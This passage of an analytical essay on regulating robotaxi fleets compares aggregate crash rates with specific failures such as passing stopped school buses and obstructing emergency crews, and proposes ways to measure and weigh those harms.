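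The evidence is thinner for emergency crews. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department in 2023 happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. It is also one of the country's busiest areas for emergency calls, so robotaxis may have met more crews there. Either way, its residents would bear more than their share of any delays. Nobody has definitively shown that any of the 74 incidents harmed a person.

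### Shared faults and unfamiliar streets

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on a given day. If they fail independently, about one gets stuck each day and other drivers go around it. If a shared fault strands all 1,000 once every 1,000 days, the average is the same, but ambulances may be unable to cross the city that day. Koopman and Widen warn that such failures undermine safety forecasts that assume cars fail independently.

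Skeptic's article replies that a company can also correct a shared fault in all its cars at once, whereas a human driver who illegally passes a school bus may never learn not to. Waymo's recalls only partly support this, because its cars kept illegally passing school buses and entering closed lanes after fleet-wide updates.

Critics also doubt that a past crash rate will hold in new places. Streetsblog NYC (2026) argues that the industry's record in Atlanta and Phoenix "tells us very little" about New York's Atlantic Avenue or Queensboro Bridge. That seems too strong, because Waymo's results have been fairly steady as it has expanded. Its reduction in injury crashes was 80% over 7.1 million miles, 80% over 127 million and 82% over 271 million. More than half of the 271 million miles came after the first 127 million, so the newer driving must have been about as safe. New York might still be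 harder, but the record is a reason to expect a low crash rate there.

The crash record is much weaker evidence of how safely the cars handle particular situations. A software release made Waymo's cars start passing stopped school buses in 2025, but those percentages did not visibly change.

### The duty to obey the law

Courts judge what a driver did in the incident before them. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics*, Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". A good record may reduce the penalty but does not change the verdict. Koopman wants robotaxis to be at least as safe in any specific situation as a careful and competent human driver.

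This argument does not depend on the odds of hitting someone, so it could justify stricter limits around school buses even if those limits prevented few injuries. Its weakness is that no fleet could always meet the standard. Even careful people make mistakes, and a fleet that drives millions of miles a week will too. Koopman does not demand perfection. He is most critical of failures in clear-cut situations, and he allows departures from traffic rules when circumstances justify them. A stopped school bus is a clear-cut situation, more so than an officer waving cars through a red light in thick smoke.

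Some of Koopman's case is about what the public will tolerate. In a reply to a reader, he concedes that judging robotaxis incident by incident is not ideal for reducing total harm, but he expects society to demand it. He may well be right, and companies would be unwise to ignore him. But a regulator also has to ask whether meeting that demand would leave more people injured.

### Harm that never becomes a crash

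In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their experience running safety programmes at the ride-hailing company Lyft. They distinguish road safety, which concerns how the car moves, from "Community Safety", which concerns the people a ride affects. Crash rates do not capture cars that block emergency crews, or passengers who cannot protect themselves or have no safe way out. They also do not capture the loss of drivers who might have noticed a crime or helped a stranger. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called 911 about 99 times for passengers who had passed out or could not get out.

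Yarin and Anand accept that drivers can be dangerous, and that many passengers, especially women, feel safer without a driver. Their definition of safety may be too broad for a vehicle regulator, since a burglar using a robotaxi as a getaway car has little to do with how well it drives. Blocking an ambulance is different because the car's own behaviour causes the delay.

Total crashes can rise even as the crash rate per mile falls, if cheap rides lead to more driving. The Autopian gives an example in which driverless cars are 20% safer per mile but increase total driving by 30%, so total crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). This is a serious objection to deploying cars that are only 10% or 20% better than people. It has less force against Waymo, which has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, because driving would have to grow more than fivefold to cancel that gain.

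### Minimum standards instead of a single score

Koopman instead proposes several minimum standards and would require a fleet to meet all of them. It would have to be no worse than human drivers on crash statistics, shift no substantial risk onto any group of road users, have no unresolved safety defects, and obey traffic law unless there was good reason not to. Exceeding one standard would not make up for missing another. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen give the example of a rule that a robotaxi should leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine is nearby with its lights and siren on, even if the robotaxi's software detects no risk of a collision.

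Choosing the minimum standards still involves the trade-offs Koopman wants to avoid. If a fleet would prevent 30 injuries a month but a city bans it for sometimes blocking ambulances, the city has in effect decided that the blockages are worse than the injuries. Koopman accepts that his approach might save somewhat fewer lives at first. That loss is smaller if a fleet that misses one standard faces limits only in the situations that standard covers, as Waymo does on California's freeways.

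Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, proposes a simpler test on behalf of Families for Safe Streets, a campaign group. Driverless cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse in any conditions they were designed for, such as freeways or bad weather. By Waymo's figures, its cars are 5.6 times safer when measured by injury crashes and about 19 times safer when measured by serious crashes, so they would meet the tenfold requirement only on the second measure.

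The second half of Conner's test is sensible but hard to apply when there are few crashes. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo would have failed it in Austin because of two crashes. A fleet could also pass both halves and still block ambulances, unless regulators treated emergency scenes as a separate set of conditions.

In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) wants NHTSA to test exceptional situations alongside ordinary driving, and manufacturers to show what their cars do when normal rules conflict with emergency directions or when the software's confidence drops. He would also define what remote assistants may authorise, record what they do, and make their authority easy to withdraw. This would have been useful in Austin, where a remote assistant wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus. However, Tsipursky does not say how often a car may fail, a question that a measured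 rate could answer.

### Counting failures at emergency scenes

The obvious way to measure how often robotaxis obstruct emergency crews is to divide the number of crews obstructed by the number of emergency scenes the robotaxis encounter. Unlike crashes per mile, this rate would not improve just because the fleet drove more miles on quiet streets. Yarin and Anand argue that companies have to agree on names for such harms before anyone can count them, as ride-hailing companies had to do for sexual assault and harassment.

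The failure rate would depend largely on how regulators define an encounter and an obstruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet obstructs 50 crews in a week. If the company counts all 50,000 emergency vehicles its cars meet, including ambulances that drive past, the rate is 0.1%. If it counts only the 500 encounters at active scenes where the car had to drive differently, the rate is 10%. Regulators would also have to decide how long a delay counts as an obstruction. They would need reports from crews as well as companies, because a car's logs may not show that an ambulance took another street to avoid it.

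### Weighing delays against crashes avoided

A rate per scene still does not show whether the delays outweigh the benefit of fewer crashes. To compare them, one can convert both into deaths and serious injuries. On this measure, a fleet does more harm than good if:

(*N* × *t* − *H*) × *q* > *C*

| Symbol | Meaning | Best available figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *N* | Emergency responses that the fleet delayed | No complete count |
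| *t* | Average delay in minutes | Known cases range from about 2 to 40 |
| *H* | Minutes of delay that human drivers would have caused over the same distance | Unknown |
| *q* | Chance that one extra minute causes a death or serious injury | Unknown for a typical emergency call |
| *C* | Serious crashes avoided, counting one victim for each | About 55 over 271 million miles, by Waymo's estimate |

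If *q* were one in 1,000, Waymo's cars would have offset the 55 crashes by adding 55,000 minutes of delay beyond what human drivers would have caused, or 11,000 delays of five minutes each. About four-fifths of the miles came after 2024, so there would have been roughly 16 delays a day across five metropolitan areas from then until June 2026, which fire departments would surely have noticed. If *q* were one in 100, 1,100 five-minute delays would be enough, or between one and two a day, which would be easier to miss.

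The crashes avoided therefore probably outweigh the delays, perhaps by a wide margin, since the publicly known delays are far fewer than either total. Each injury crash avoided may also free an ambulance for someone else. But the result depends heavily on *q*, and harm does not increase evenly with time. A five-minute delay can be fatal in a cardiac arrest but make no difference to a broken wrist. To estimate *q* properly, researchers would need to match dispatch records with each patient's outcome.

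This calculation also compares the full fleet with no fleet, so it has little bearing on a recall that improves the software while the cars stay in service.

### Separate tests for permission and recalls

It makes sense to use crash rates mainly to decide whether a fleet may operate and grow, and specific failures to decide what the company must fix, because each test catches problems that the other misses. A recall requires an identifiable fault. Koopman points out that a fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old might have no such fault, yet make the roads more dangerous if it replaced most other drivers. A crash-rate test would catch that fleet, but it would miss an otherwise safe fleet that passes stopped school buses.

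A new company has no driverless record to judge, so a state would have to start it with a small fleet. Injury crashes are common enough to judge a small fleet by. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes over five million miles, while a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about three. The state would also have to require companies to report their mileage, which most do not publish.

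Under this arrangement, states would decide whether robotaxis may operate, as they do now, and NHTSA would handle recalls. But a robotaxi that delays an ambulance without endangering anyone nearby could pass both tests, because the delay doesn't affect the crash rate and may not count as a safety defect under federal law. States could close that gap by requiring permit holders to maintain a low rate of obstruction at emergency scenes.
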